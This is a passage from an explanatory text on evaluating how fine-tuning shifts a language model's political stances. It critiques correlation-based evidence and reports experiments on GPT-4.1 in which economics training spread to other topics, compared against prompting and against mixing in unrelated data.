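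These figures also can't separate the effect of SFT from what the model already did. The correlation was 0.91 before SFT and 0.93 after it, and with only eight issues, the 95% interval for 0.91 runs from about 0.57 to 0.98. Ceron and colleagues themselves think that most of the political leaning comes from pretraining. The missing comparison is between the base model's stances and those in the SFT data, which it had not yet seen. If that correlation were also about 0.9, the 0.93 would be no evidence that SFT had any effect on the model's stances.

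A more informative test would check whether the model moved furthest on the issues where it had been furthest from the SFT data. For each issue, an evaluator could plot the change in the model's share of support against its starting gap from the data. Both quantities are calculated from the model's share before fine-tuning, so the evaluator needs a separate sample of the original model's responses for each. Otherwise, sampling error in that share will produce a correlation by itself.

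The pretraining data were slightly against an open foreign policy, while the base model was in favour. This mismatch may reflect the choice of questions more than a failure to learn, because the voting guides' statements were mostly about the European Union and the pretraining documents were about subjects such as the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

### Topics the dataset never mentions

Fidelity is undefined on a topic that the dataset doesn't cover. The 200 economics questions of Graham and colleagues contain no responses about criminal justice, so they provide no distribution to compare with the model's answers on that topic. An evaluator who used the economics answers as the target, expecting a model trained on right-leaning economics to lean equally far right on crime, would be relying on their own assumption about which opinions go together.

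An evaluator can measure how much fine-tuning changed the model's stances, preferably by comparing copies trained on opposite stances. Training on left-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1's stances on ten topics outside economics an average of 0.17 to the left on the judge's scale from 0 to 1, and training on right-leaning answers moved them 0.19 to the right. Answers to control questions about hobbies and games barely moved, so a general change in tone is an unlikely explanation.

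The researchers also checked whether examples in the prompt would have the same effect without training. Five right-leaning economics answers in the prompt moved the original model 0.21 to the right on new economics questions, nearly as far as fine-tuning did (0.26). On criminal justice, the same prompts moved it 0.07 to the left, while fine-tuning moved it 0.28 to the right. So with right-leaning answers, the spread to other topics came mostly from the training. Prompts with left-leaning answers reproduced much more of the spread.

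Ordinary business data can have similar effects. A set of 50 workplace questions, answered in the style of a human resources consultant who stresses diversity and inclusion, moved the model 0.15 to the left on the same ten topics.

Mixing in unrelated data weakens the effect. When the researchers added one generic example on subjects such as programming for every economics example, the average leftward shift fell from 0.20 to 0.10. (The main text gives 0.17 for the unmixed model, which would make the reduction about 40% instead of half.) The rightward shift fell to 0.02 and remained significant on only two of the ten topics. Graham and colleagues suggest that the rightward shift was harder to sustain because GPT-4.1 already leaned left. Real fine-tuning sets such as OLMo 2's contain far more unrelated material, so the effect may well be smaller there, but the researchers tested only one ratio,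 which isn't enough to estimate how much smaller.
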